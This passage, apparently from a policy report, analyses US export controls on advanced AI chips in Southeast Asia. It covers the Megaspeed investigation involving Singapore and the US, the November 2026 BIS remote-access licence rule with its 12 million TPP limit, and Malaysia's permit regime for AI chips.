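Evidence held by a company in another country is also hard to obtain. Police can informally ask their counterparts there for help, but those counterparts can then share only what they already hold or what the company volunteers. Forcing the company to hand over records usually takes a formal request for mutual legal assistance, which the other government can refuse.

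| Method | What it can show | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a supplier at home | What the supplier sold, and to whom | Nobody's abroad |
| Post-shipment verification | Whether the goods are there that day | Host government and the company |
| Request to foreign police | What they know or can get voluntarily | Foreign police |
| Formal request for evidence | Records that a court can order a company to produce | Foreign government, and often a court |

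Inspectors are also scarce. BIS made somewhat more than 1,000 end-use checks a year in the early 2020s, across dozens of countries and all kinds of controlled goods, so it can probably make only a small number of checks on AI chips in any one hub.

They don't have to see every machine, though. Suppose a fraction f of a buyer's servers is missing, and an inspector picks n serial numbers at random and asks to see those machines. The chance that at least one is missing is about:

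1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10% of the servers are missing, an inspector who checks a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of detecting the shortfall. If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspector needs to check about 300 servers to raise it to 95%. For a buyer with 16,000 servers, 1% is 160 servers, worth about $45 million at Lui's price.

Inspectors can learn a great deal from one well-prepared visit to a large buyer. A shortage of inspectors matters more when smugglers spread their orders over many small companies, because each company needs its own visit.

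The calculation assumes that the inspector has a full delivery list to sample from, that the operator can't pass off a replica as the real machine, and that nobody moves servers from one site to another between visits. To rule out such moves by a company with data centres in several countries, inspectors would have to visit all the sites at about the same time, with the consent of each government.

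### Two investigations that began separately

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Singapore's police and customs service began their own in February 2025, into possible false declarations about server purchases by several companies. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, says her government learned of BIS's interest only around June 2025, when BIS wanted to inspect the company (CNA, *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*). By her account, the two governments were investigating the same company for about four months before Singapore learned of the US investigation.

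| Date | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | Commerce opens an investigation |
| February 2025 | Police and customs open an investigation | – |
| May 2025 | – | Commerce asks Nvidia for its sales records |
| June 2025 | Police question the chief executive and take her passport | BIS inspects Megaspeed; the Justice Department later takes the lead |
| July 2025 | Officials ask for help with Super Micro | – |
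| From September 2025 | Police repeat the request to the Justice Department and the FBI | – |
| February 2026 | Police warn the former chief executive and return her passport | – |
| 23 November 2026 | – | BIS adds Megaspeed and six other firms to the Entity List |

The US investigators began with the supplier, asking Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, a request that needed no foreign government's consent. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. Singapore's investigators had access to the buyer but needed records from Super Micro, which is in California.

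### The inspection of June 2025

BIS agents inspected Megaspeed together with Singapore law enforcement officials and interviewed Alice Huang, then the company's chief executive. *Singapore’s Nvidia Revelations Raise New Questions About Commerce’s Paused Chip Probe* (2026), an article on the conservative American news site RedState, dates the inspection to 24 June and describes it as voluntary. According to The Straits Times, the agents looked at goods, documents and compliance with the declared end use.

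Neither account gives the result of the inspection, and the two US departments left it out of their joint statement. The departments said that the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation after the inspection, which suggests that the visit did not clear the company. But prosecutors may have acted mainly on other evidence, such as Nvidia's records.

RedState relays a report that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, stopped the Commerce investigation after Nvidia intervened. The departments did not mention any halt. They said they were publishing their timeline partly to correct inaccurate reporting, but did not say which reports they meant.

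The agents could count only the machines at the site they visited. Megaspeed has subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand, and Singapore's government cannot authorise American inspectors to enter data centres in either country.

### The warning to the former chief executive

Singapore police questioned Alice Huang on the day of the inspection. They took her passport because she did not live in Singapore and they wanted her to stay available. They kept it for eight months.

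In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence to show she had committed an offence over the server declarations. They gave her a stern warning because they assessed that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. A stern warning is an alternative to prosecution and does not count as a conviction. Singapore also barred her from returning. She got her passport back on 26 February and left the same day.

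Her role is unclear from public sources. The Straits Times describes her as a director and managing director from March to November 2023. The US departments call her the chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025. Singapore's government describes her as a former chief executive, chairperson and key controller, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*. If she stopped being a director in 2023, a supplier that checked only the current directors in 2024 would have missed one of the people who ran the company.

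The re-entry ban makes it harder for the police to question Alice Huang in person about Megaspeed, the company she used to run. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

### Servers that Singapore could not follow

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that Singapore did not have full information on where the chips had gone. Investigators knew that some servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and suspected that part of the equipment had continued to China. According to Wong's remarks as reported by the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, some of the chips never physically entered Singapore, which limits what his officials can investigate.

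If servers passed through Singapore, Singapore Customs should have an export declaration naming a Malaysian destination. It can compare that with what the company told its supplier, if the supplier hands over the paperwork. It needs Malaysia's help to learn whether the servers stayed there. If servers went straight from a factory to another country, the only evidence in Singapore may be a local company's invoices and bank records, which the police can normally demand but Customs can't.

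The company's purchases may also have continued after Nvidia cut it off. ABC Color cites US media reports that Megaspeed's operations included more than $800 million of chip purchases bound for Malaysia between July 2025 and February 2026, all after Nvidia's "no sell" decision. The figure could include late deliveries of earlier orders. It could also include purchases from server makers or distributors that already had stock and may not have known about Nvidia's private blacklist.

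### The dispute over cooperation

On 12 November 2026 Singapore's Home Affairs ministry said that it had repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help with Super Micro but had received only "limited information or assistance". An anonymous source told CBS News that the two agencies were "not forthcoming".

Ministers have been more diplomatic. Teo said she did not want to speculate for the Justice Department or the FBI, and that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information. Asked whether Washington had done enough, Wong said not all of the information had been forthcoming, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

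The American departments have not answered the complaint directly. Their joint statement describes the June 2025 inspection as carried out with Singapore and does not mention Super Micro or any request for records.

A plausible explanation is that American prosecutors were protecting their own cases. In autumn 2025 the Justice Department was leading the criminal investigation of Megaspeed. It was probably also preparing the case against people linked to Super Micro, since it indicted them in March 2026. Prosecutors often withhold evidence from a live investigation, even from friendly governments, in case it reaches a suspect. If so, the refusal was understandable, but it left Singapore without evidence it needed while it was still holding a suspect's passport.

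The two governments can work together when they want to. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Investigating Two Foreign Nationals In Money Laundering Investigation* (2026) describes active cooperation with American and other partners against the Prince Holding Group, which police call a transnational scam syndicate. The trouble over Megaspeed therefore seems specific to that case rather than the result of a general lack of contact between the two police forces.

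Super Micro rejects Singapore's account. It says it has worked openly with the authorities in Singapore, Taiwan and the United States, and that Megaspeed was never its customer. Teo says Singapore received very little support from the company, and that Singaporean officials believe Super Micro servers were involved.

Both sides could be right about the sales. If Megaspeed bought Super Micro machines through a reseller, Super Micro's order records would list the reseller as the buyer. Investigators would then need the serial numbers of Megaspeed's servers, which Super Micro could match to the original orders. This would take more work than looking up a customer's name, and Super Micro would have to do most of it. But a purchase through a reseller would not explain a failure to answer the request at all, so the two sides would still disagree about cooperation.

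### The Entity List decision

On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding seven companies to the Entity List.

| Company | Listed under | Link to Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International | Singapore | – |
| Swiftdata | Singapore | Parent company |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) | Singapore | Alibaba subsidiary with a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix |
| MSFusion | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
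| Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Thailand | Subsidiary |

Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an item subject to US export rules to one of the seven entities now needs a licence, which BIS will refuse by default. This covers spare parts and software as well as chips. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that shipments already under way can go ahead if they are completed within 30 days of the filing, or by about 23 December.

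Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a post on a news blog, points out that BIS based the rule on a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion and did not say that any diversion took place. BIS named no particular chips or recipients.

That meets the legal test in an earlier rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Officials need reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that a company has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee from several departments decides, and the company gets no hearing beforehand.

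BIS has sometimes given more detail. When it listed a group of Pakistani firms in 2024, it named the military buyer they had allegedly served as front companies or purchasing agents (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). BIS may have said less about Megaspeed because the criminal investigation is still open and prosecutors would not want to reveal their evidence. The lack of detail makes the decision harder for outsiders to assess and for the companies to contest.

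Megaspeed said on 12 November that it had hired an American law firm to review its compliance with US export controls and make a full inventory of its GPUs. On 15 November, still before the listing, it said its business was "legitimate and lawful". It did not respond to The Straits Times about the listing. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that owns Apex, says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will pursue all legal avenues. An inventory with serial numbers and locations could support Megaspeed's denial if someone independent could compare it with the manufacturers' records and visit the sites.

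Critics question the timing and reach of the listing. It came 17 months after the inspection, and only after press reports of a relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made the case front-page news. Senator Maria Cantwell had complained in a 15 November letter that the Commerce Department delayed restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings (MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*).

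Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, noted that BIS left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods produced with American technology. He argues that without it the listing has essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because most of them are made in Taiwan.

Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* gives the better answer. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips already applies worldwide, so an H100 made in Taiwan is subject to US rules whether or not the buyer has a Footnote 4 designation. The listing adds a presumption of denial, which is stricter than the ordinary licence requirement Washington had introduced for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand a week earlier. McGuire's point holds for less powerful foreign-made chips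 that fall outside the advanced-chip rule.

The listing does not recover servers that Megaspeed already has or bind anyone under Singapore law. It also would not cover new companies under other names until BIS identified them.

### The arrangement under discussion

Wong said in Canberra on 24 November that Singapore and the United States were trying to work out "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", along with ways to share information. He gave no terms or date for the mechanism. A week earlier, Teo and Kessler had met and agreed to follow up on practical arrangements that would let users in Singapore keep their access to advanced American technology.

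The idea fits Singapore's policy of not enforcing other countries' controls, since American officials would enforce American rules themselves. It would be an improvement if it gave them regular access at short notice, because BIS could then inspect a buyer before suspicions had built up for a year. But it would have to settle what happens when a company refuses an inspection. If the June 2025 check was voluntary, Megaspeed could presumably have said no, and a smuggler would have good reason to refuse.

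Physical inspections in Singapore would also cover the chips that raise the fewest doubts. Wong says his government knows "exactly" how chips are deployed in local data centres, but those chips are a tiny share of what companies buy through Singapore. Access to the buyers' contracts, invoices and payment records would be more useful than inspections. But the Strategic Goods (Control) Act limits what Customs can share without consent, so Singapore might need to change the law or make consent a condition of exporting servers.

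Singapore also needs information from the American side. If BIS could inspect companies in Singapore but Singapore police still had to wait for Super Micro's files, the problem of the past year would continue. Inspecting servers in Malaysia, where much of Megaspeed's hardware was supposed to go, would also require the Malaysian government's agreement.

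## The US licence rule of November 2026

A week before it put Megaspeed on the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that affects far more of the region's chip trade. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, Federal Register document 2026-23529) requires a US licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. It also requires a licence to supply any data centre outside the United States that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. Other provisions tighten the controls on foundries that make chips for Chinese designers and formally repeal the Diffusion Rule.

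BIS is part of the Commerce Department, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick disagree about China's access to advanced chips, and that Bessent publicly blamed Lutnick's department for the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed. Lutnick's officials will now decide applications under a rule that Bessent's department helped write, which makes it hard to predict how strict they will be.

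### The licence for five countries

Until November 2026 an ordinary Malaysian company could buy H100 servers from California without a US licence. The seller now has to apply to BIS for one. The requirement also covers re-exports and sales within a country, so a Johor data centre needs a licence to sell its old servers to a neighbour. BIS kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule, so a Singapore company that buys servers in Taiwan and ships them straight to Malaysia also needs a US licence. Singapore itself requires neither a permit nor registration for such a shipment.

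The requirement doesn't apply if the final recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. The supplier must instead report each month's sales to BIS by the first business day of the next month. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, any further end users, the destination, the product, its control classification and TPP, the quantity and the date. Serial numbers are not on the list, though inspectors would need them to match a machine in a rack to a reported sale.

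The exemption may also be open to abuse. The firms in three of the American smuggling cases, ALX, Hao Global and Earthmade, all operated from the United States. They were sellers or exporters, not declared end users, but a smuggler with an American shell company could try naming the shell company's Malaysian subsidiary as the end user. The supplier would then report the sale to BIS afterwards instead of applying for a licence beforehand.

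BIS will decide applications case by case. It will consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the destination country's export controls, and how well that country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. The last two factors have little to do with the applicant, so a blameless company in Singapore could lose an order because BIS thinks Singapore Customs checks too few shipments, or because Singapore's law stops Customs from sharing a file.

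This gives hub governments a new reason to tighten their own controls. Singapore can point to its fraud prosecutions and the joint inspection of Megaspeed, but its control list omits single H100s, and its law would make it hard to share records about them with BIS. The test, as the National Law Review describes it, has no minimum standard and no weights for its factors, so Singapore cannot tell how much a change to the list would help its companies. Tan See Leng made much the same complaint about the Diffusion Rule's tiers.

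The five countries also face less favourable terms than some that Washington has long classed as security or missile-technology risks. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, applications for most of those older groups have a presumption of approval, as do applications for the United Arab Emirates, which has had separate terms since July. China and the other arms-embargoed countries still face a presumption of denial for most chips.

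BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. The consequences could include import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. The commerce secretary can add countries to the five after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Singapore could probably rebut a charge of tolerance if someone had lied to a supplier, but it would have a harder time if a trader honestly declared a box of loose H100s for Shenzhen and Customs let it through.

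### The limit on computing power for Chinese companies

The second licence requirement concerns remote access by Chinese companies. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China.

The new control applies to a supplier who knows that chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Restricted companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is equivalent to just under 758 H100s.

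| Hardware | TPP per unit | Smallest number above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips, or 95 servers of eight |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

At the price Greg Lui allegedly paid, 95 H100 servers would cost about $27 million, and they would draw roughly one megawatt. In May 2025, BIS had advised exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts, so the new limit reaches much smaller operations. The hypothetical Johor order of 100 servers, at 12.7 million TPP, would exceed the limit if the operator rented every machine to Chinese companies.

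A company could still train a large model within the limit. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A tenant with 757 H100s, the most the limit allows, could do that much work in about five months. The limit would mainly obstruct the largest training runs of 2026, which need far more computing power.

It also applies to the data centre, not the tenant. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators without any of them needing a licence. BIS anticipated part of this by counting "linked data centers" together, meaning sites whose networks let them share work as a single pool. Three sites sharing one training run would probably count as linked, but three sites running separate projects probably would not.

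The control also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as including a customer outside the restricted countries that trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. For example, a Singapore start-up might rent 800 H100s in Johor to build a model for a client in Beijing. Although the data centre has no Chinese customer, its supplier needs a licence if the supplier knows about the project.

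Computing power is exempt if it is used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and posts on shopping sites and social media, and the supplier files details with BIS. The Straits Times describes this as an exemption for companies such as TikTok's local operations, but it depends on how the computing power is used. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, could rent chips to rank videos, but if it used the same chips to train a chatbot and the total passed the limit, the operator would need a licence.

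The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them are not exported. A Chinese company that cannot rent 800 H100s in Johor without a licence may still be able to rent them in Virginia under this rule. That looks odd if the aim is to limit China's computing power, though American officials can obtain records far more easily from an operator in Virginia than from one in Johor.

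### What suppliers and data centres must find out

An end-user statement from the data centre is no longer enough. A supplier must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses or is unable to provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Under the American rules, knowledge already includes awareness that such a use is highly probable.

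The obligation continues after delivery. If an operator in Johor starts with only Malaysian customers and takes on a Chinese tenant above the limit a year later, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country. The operator then has to apply for a licence, even if it bought the servers from a local dealer and has never dealt with an American company. Suppliers that sell without a licence must warn their buyers of this obligation.

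These duties address a weakness in the earlier cases, where a buyer who lied mostly had to convince a manufacturer's staff. They still depend on companies telling the truth about ownership. A data centre can check a company register, but it will struggle to find out that a Singapore director is acting for someone in Shenzhen.

### When the rule applies

Both licence requirements took effect on publication, 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and other law firms' accounts confirm. A 90-day delay applies only to data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies and want to continue. Much of the confusion in Southeast Asia has been about these dates, and the Straits Times incorrectly reported that the whole rule would take effect 90 days after publication.

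| Date | Effect |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS posts the rule for public inspection |
| 19 November 2026 | Publication; both licence requirements begin |
| 19 December 2026 | Qualifying shipments already on their way must be complete |
| 18 or 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Existing data centres with restricted customers must have a licence |

The last three dates follow from periods of 30, 60 and 90 days. Law firms differ by a day on the comment deadline, probably because 18 January is a federal holiday. The comment period does not delay the rule, since an interim final rule binds companies while BIS considers whether to amend it.

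Press reports have also been unclear about what the February deadline requires. Some say that operators have 90 days to apply, but the rule's text requires them to obtain a licence in that time, so an application still pending in late February may not be enough. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story, says cloud providers must prove that their end users include no restricted companies. But an operator with no such customers would not need this licence, which is for operators that have them and hope to keep them.

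A more basic problem with the deadline is that BIS did not define "significant". A&O Shearman thinks it is reasonable to expect the word to mean more than 12 million TPP, which would match the limit for new shipments. If BIS means something lower, a Johor operator with 700 H100s rented to a Chinese company could miss the deadline without knowing that it applied. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule does not identify the prohibition from which such a licence would give relief. Operators who fail to obtain one "face future export restrictions", which is vague but serious for a business that will need new chips and spare parts.

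### Whether the renting was already illegal

BIS claims that some of this trade has been unlawful since 2023, based on the words "for an entity" in the earlier ban. It now says the phrase covers chips installed in another country if a Chinese company bought them indirectly or used more than half of the data centre's computing power from abroad. It wants companies that broke the ban under this interpretation to report themselves.

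The old ban and the new limit catch different data centres. In the examples below, a single Chinese company is the only restricted customer.

| Data centre | Rented to the Chinese company | 2023 ban, as BIS reads it | New 12 million TPP limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 H100s | 500 (100%) | Covered | Below the limit |
| 1,000 H100s | 800 (80%) | Covered | Above the limit |
| 4,000 H100s | 1,200 (30%) | Not covered | Above the limit |

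A small operator that stays under 12 million TPP is therefore not necessarily safe. If the Johor operator with 100 servers rented 94 of them to a Chinese company, it would be just below the new limit but well above the 50% mark.

Many in the industry dispute BIS's reading. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. The bill would extend BIS's authority to chips that foreign adversaries use through the cloud, so BIS's support for it is awkward now that the agency says it already had much of that authority.

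BIS can reply that the 2023 ban regulates the seller of the chips, not the cloud service. A server maker that ships 500 H100s to Johor knowing that a Chinese company will use all of them is arguably shipping them for that company, whoever owns the data centre. This argument is persuasive where the Chinese company arranged the purchase or reserved the whole site in advance. It is much less persuasive as a basis for punishing sellers who relied on BIS's advice and shipped to a data centre that later found a large Chinese tenant. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable".

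The new limit's reach after delivery is also in doubt. BIS has clear authority over chips subject to its rules, and a change in their use has long counted as a transfer. But WilmerHale questions whether the 2018 export control statute lets BIS regulate a foreign company's rental contracts. No court had ruled on this by early December 2026, and companies that need BIS's goodwill for their next order may be reluctant to sue.

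### Why these five countries

BIS says the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". There is considerable published evidence for Malaysia and Singapore, including the forwarders in the ALX and Earthmade cases and the server imports from Malaysia that China recorded but Malaysia did not. Another prosecution involves a route through Thailand. The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand* describes a July 2025 draft that named only Malaysia and Thailand, so Washington's suspicion had widened before the final rule. None of the US criminal cases with published details involves a route through Brazil.

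The best argument for the licence is that it requires an official check before the sale, which Singapore's fraud law cannot provide. A buyer who orders from Dell, Super Micro and Asus now appears in three applications to BIS, which can add up the orders and ask where the buyer will house so many servers. But BIS still relies largely on the applicant's documents and has few inspectors to verify them.

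The main complaint in Singapore is unequal treatment. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*, Ramkishen Rajan, an economist at the National University of Singapore, said that two companies in the same building could face quite different rules because of where their headquarters are. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of Digital Realty, an American data centre company, said the company might have a "better operating advantage".

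Washington has a reason for the distinction, since US courts can reach an American parent's assets, records and executives. In the break-even model, such a company has more to lose from being caught. But the exemption covers every company with an American parent, including new and unknown ones, while an established Singapore operator with government customers has to apply. A test based on a company's record would match the risk better. The 12 million TPP limit does not make this distinction, since it also applies to data centres that American companies run abroad.

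Honest buyers have to do much of the compliance work. In The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, the regional customs leader at the accounting firm PwC points out that buyers must tell suppliers who will eventually use the equipment, which they may not know. Existing contracts may not entitle a data centre to demand this information from its customers. He adds that at least four of the ten businesses BIS penalised in 2026 had dedicated trade compliance staff, so hiring specialists does not guarantee that a company will avoid penalties. The cost of specialists is also harder to bear for a research company buying two servers than for a large operator that can spread it over thousands.

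### The first effects

On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told server makers to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to three people familiar with the matter, Dell and Super Micro had told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. Nvidia declined to comment, and the Singapore government has said the reports are unconfirmed. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) says it was unclear whether the halt would be temporary. Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) cites one source who called the halt a stopgap until Washington clarifies how to obtain licences and said American-owned operators appeared to be exempt.

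If the reports are right, the immediate effect is harsher than the rule, which allows any sale that BIS approves. A supplier facing a presumption of knowledge has good reason to stop all sales until it understands what evidence will satisfy BIS. One cloud executive told the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply for the licence while the 90 days were running, and called it "sheer chaos in the region".

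The project most clearly affected so far is one by Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to lease advanced computing power to ByteDance. Two people told the Financial Times that some bankers had stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million and that ByteDance might drop the deal. Neither company responded to the newspaper. The new limit targets this kind of arrangement, and lenders reacted within days, without waiting for BIS to refuse a licence. Projects for other customers could also suffer if banks cannot tell which tenants have Chinese owners.

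Singtel, Singapore's largest telecoms company, expects the rule to have a "minimal" impact. It says it re-exports none of the Nvidia chips it buys for RE:AI, a service that rents computing power to customers in Singapore, mostly public bodies and research agencies. It also says specialist AI cloud companies have contracts for only an insignificant part of the capacity at Nxera, its data centre business. Singtel will work with the government to obtain the licences it needs.

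The rule poses little risk to RE:AI's chips because most are already in place. Singtel has installed four of its planned six megawatts and does not need a licence to keep using them for local customers. The other two are due from January 2027, the start of the fourth quarter of Singtel's 2027 financial year. If those chips have not yet arrived, their sale to Singtel, a well-known company with local public-sector users, will need BIS approval. A refusal or long delay would be hard to explain by concerns about Singtel and would suggest that BIS was giving heavy weight to Singapore's own export controls.

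## What other hubs do and what each gains or loses by enforcing

BIS now considers a country's own export controls when it decides whether companies there may buy advanced chips, so a hub government's enforcement can increase or reduce its companies' access to them. Malaysia has a permit rule specifically for AI chips, and Singapore does not. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has easier access to chips than either, largely because of its military and financial support for the United States. Hong Kong does not enforce the American controls, and the United States treats it as part of China.

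### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 controls the export, transshipment, transit and brokering of listed goods. On 14 July 2025 the official who administers the Act used Section 12, a catch-all for unlisted goods, to issue a directive on advanced AI chips. The directive covers chips above set performance levels and computers containing them, according to a law firm's summary, Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025). The directive's category codes, 3U090 and 4U090, resemble the American 3A090 and 4A090, so Malaysia probably borrowed the American definitions. If so, the directive covers a single H100, which is below the threshold on Singapore's list.

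Traders must give the Malaysian government at least 30 days' notice before they export high-performance US AI chips or move them through the country, if they know or believe that someone may use the chips for a "restricted activity". The government then decides whether to grant a permit. Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act defines a restricted activity as one that supports weapons of mass destruction or the means of delivering them, or a transaction with people engaged in such work. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners concludes that, on a plain reading, a trader with no reason to suspect a weapons link doesn't have to give notice.

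The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) describes a much broader rule. The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations* reports that in July 2025 the ministry announced a permit requirement for all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin. The ministry repeated this in November 2026. Suppose a trader in Johor sends H100s to a Shenzhen company that runs a chatbot. According to the ministry he needs a permit, but according to the law firm he doesn't have to notify anyone. If prosecutors charged him, he would have a respectable defence. The ministry could remove the doubt by adding the chips to its Strategic Items List, a step it said in July 2025 it was reviewing.

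Malaysia's maximum penalties are heavier than Singapore's for individuals but not always for companies. An individual who knowingly breaks section 12 faces up to 10 years in prison, against two for a first offender in Singapore. A company faces a fine of up to RM20 million (about US$4.9 million), while Singapore's maximum rises to three times the value of the goods, so Malaysia's is larger only for batches worth less than about $1.6 million. For the 27 servers that Greg Lui allegedly ordered for $7.6 million, the maximum Malaysian fine would be about 64% of the purchase price. In the break-even model, with a resale price of 150, diversion would become unprofitable once the chance of seizure passed about 19%, compared with 9% under Singapore's maximum fine.

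### What Malaysia has done with the rule

The Megaspeed affair was the first prominent test of the rule, and the government's position changed almost daily. On 10 November 2026 Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, said Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request (The Straits Times, *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*). Two days later he said he could not see what law he would use to investigate a company that bought GPUs for its own data centres (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026).

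On 13 November, however, MITI said it was checking with customs whether imported chips had left the country, and denied having cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* reports that MITI officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but MITI called these visits routine monitoring. On 18 November, Johari was still waiting for documentary evidence of re-exports, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*.

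A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said that Malaysia had not approved the shipments. If any restricted chips did leave, someone broke the permit rule as MITI interprets it. By then the government had promised to tell data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve the companies on the US Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That goes further than the listing, which restricts supplies of US-controlled goods but does not forbid a Malaysian landlord to rent out a server room. The government also says that only two of the three companies BIS listed under Malaysia are Malaysian. The third may be PT Megaspeed International, since "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company.

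Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips, so its officials have no list of the chips in the country to check departures against. Johari told parliament on 1 December that "we do not even know who is importing these chips" and asked Washington for the names, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. BIS should soon be able to supply much of that list from the licence applications and monthly reports that the November rule requires. BIS would still have to agree to share the information, and neither source covers chips that arrived earlier.

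Johari also plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of controlled GPUs they import. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, the Digital Ministry expects to table a data centre bill in 2027. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says many operators provide only the building, power and cooling, and may know little about who uses the computing power. A count of imported GPUs would therefore help officials notice missing hardware, but they would learn much less from it about remote access.

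### The export control clause in Malaysia's trade deal

Malaysia and the United States reached a trade agreement in October 2025. The US Trade Representative's summary, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, mentions cooperation on export controls in general terms. Critics describe a much stronger commitment. Hector (2025), writing on a Malaysian blog, quotes Article 5.2 as requiring Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the US" and to help restrict its nationals from dealing with companies on the Entity List.

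If the quotation is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with MITI's statement of 13 November 2026 that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls. MITI expects companies to take those controls into account, which is nearly the same as Singapore's position. The quotation and the statement could be consistent if Malaysia meant to align by passing its own laws, as it did with the chip directive three months before the agreement. But aligning with "all" American controls would also require rules on Chinese companies renting computing power, and Malaysia has none.

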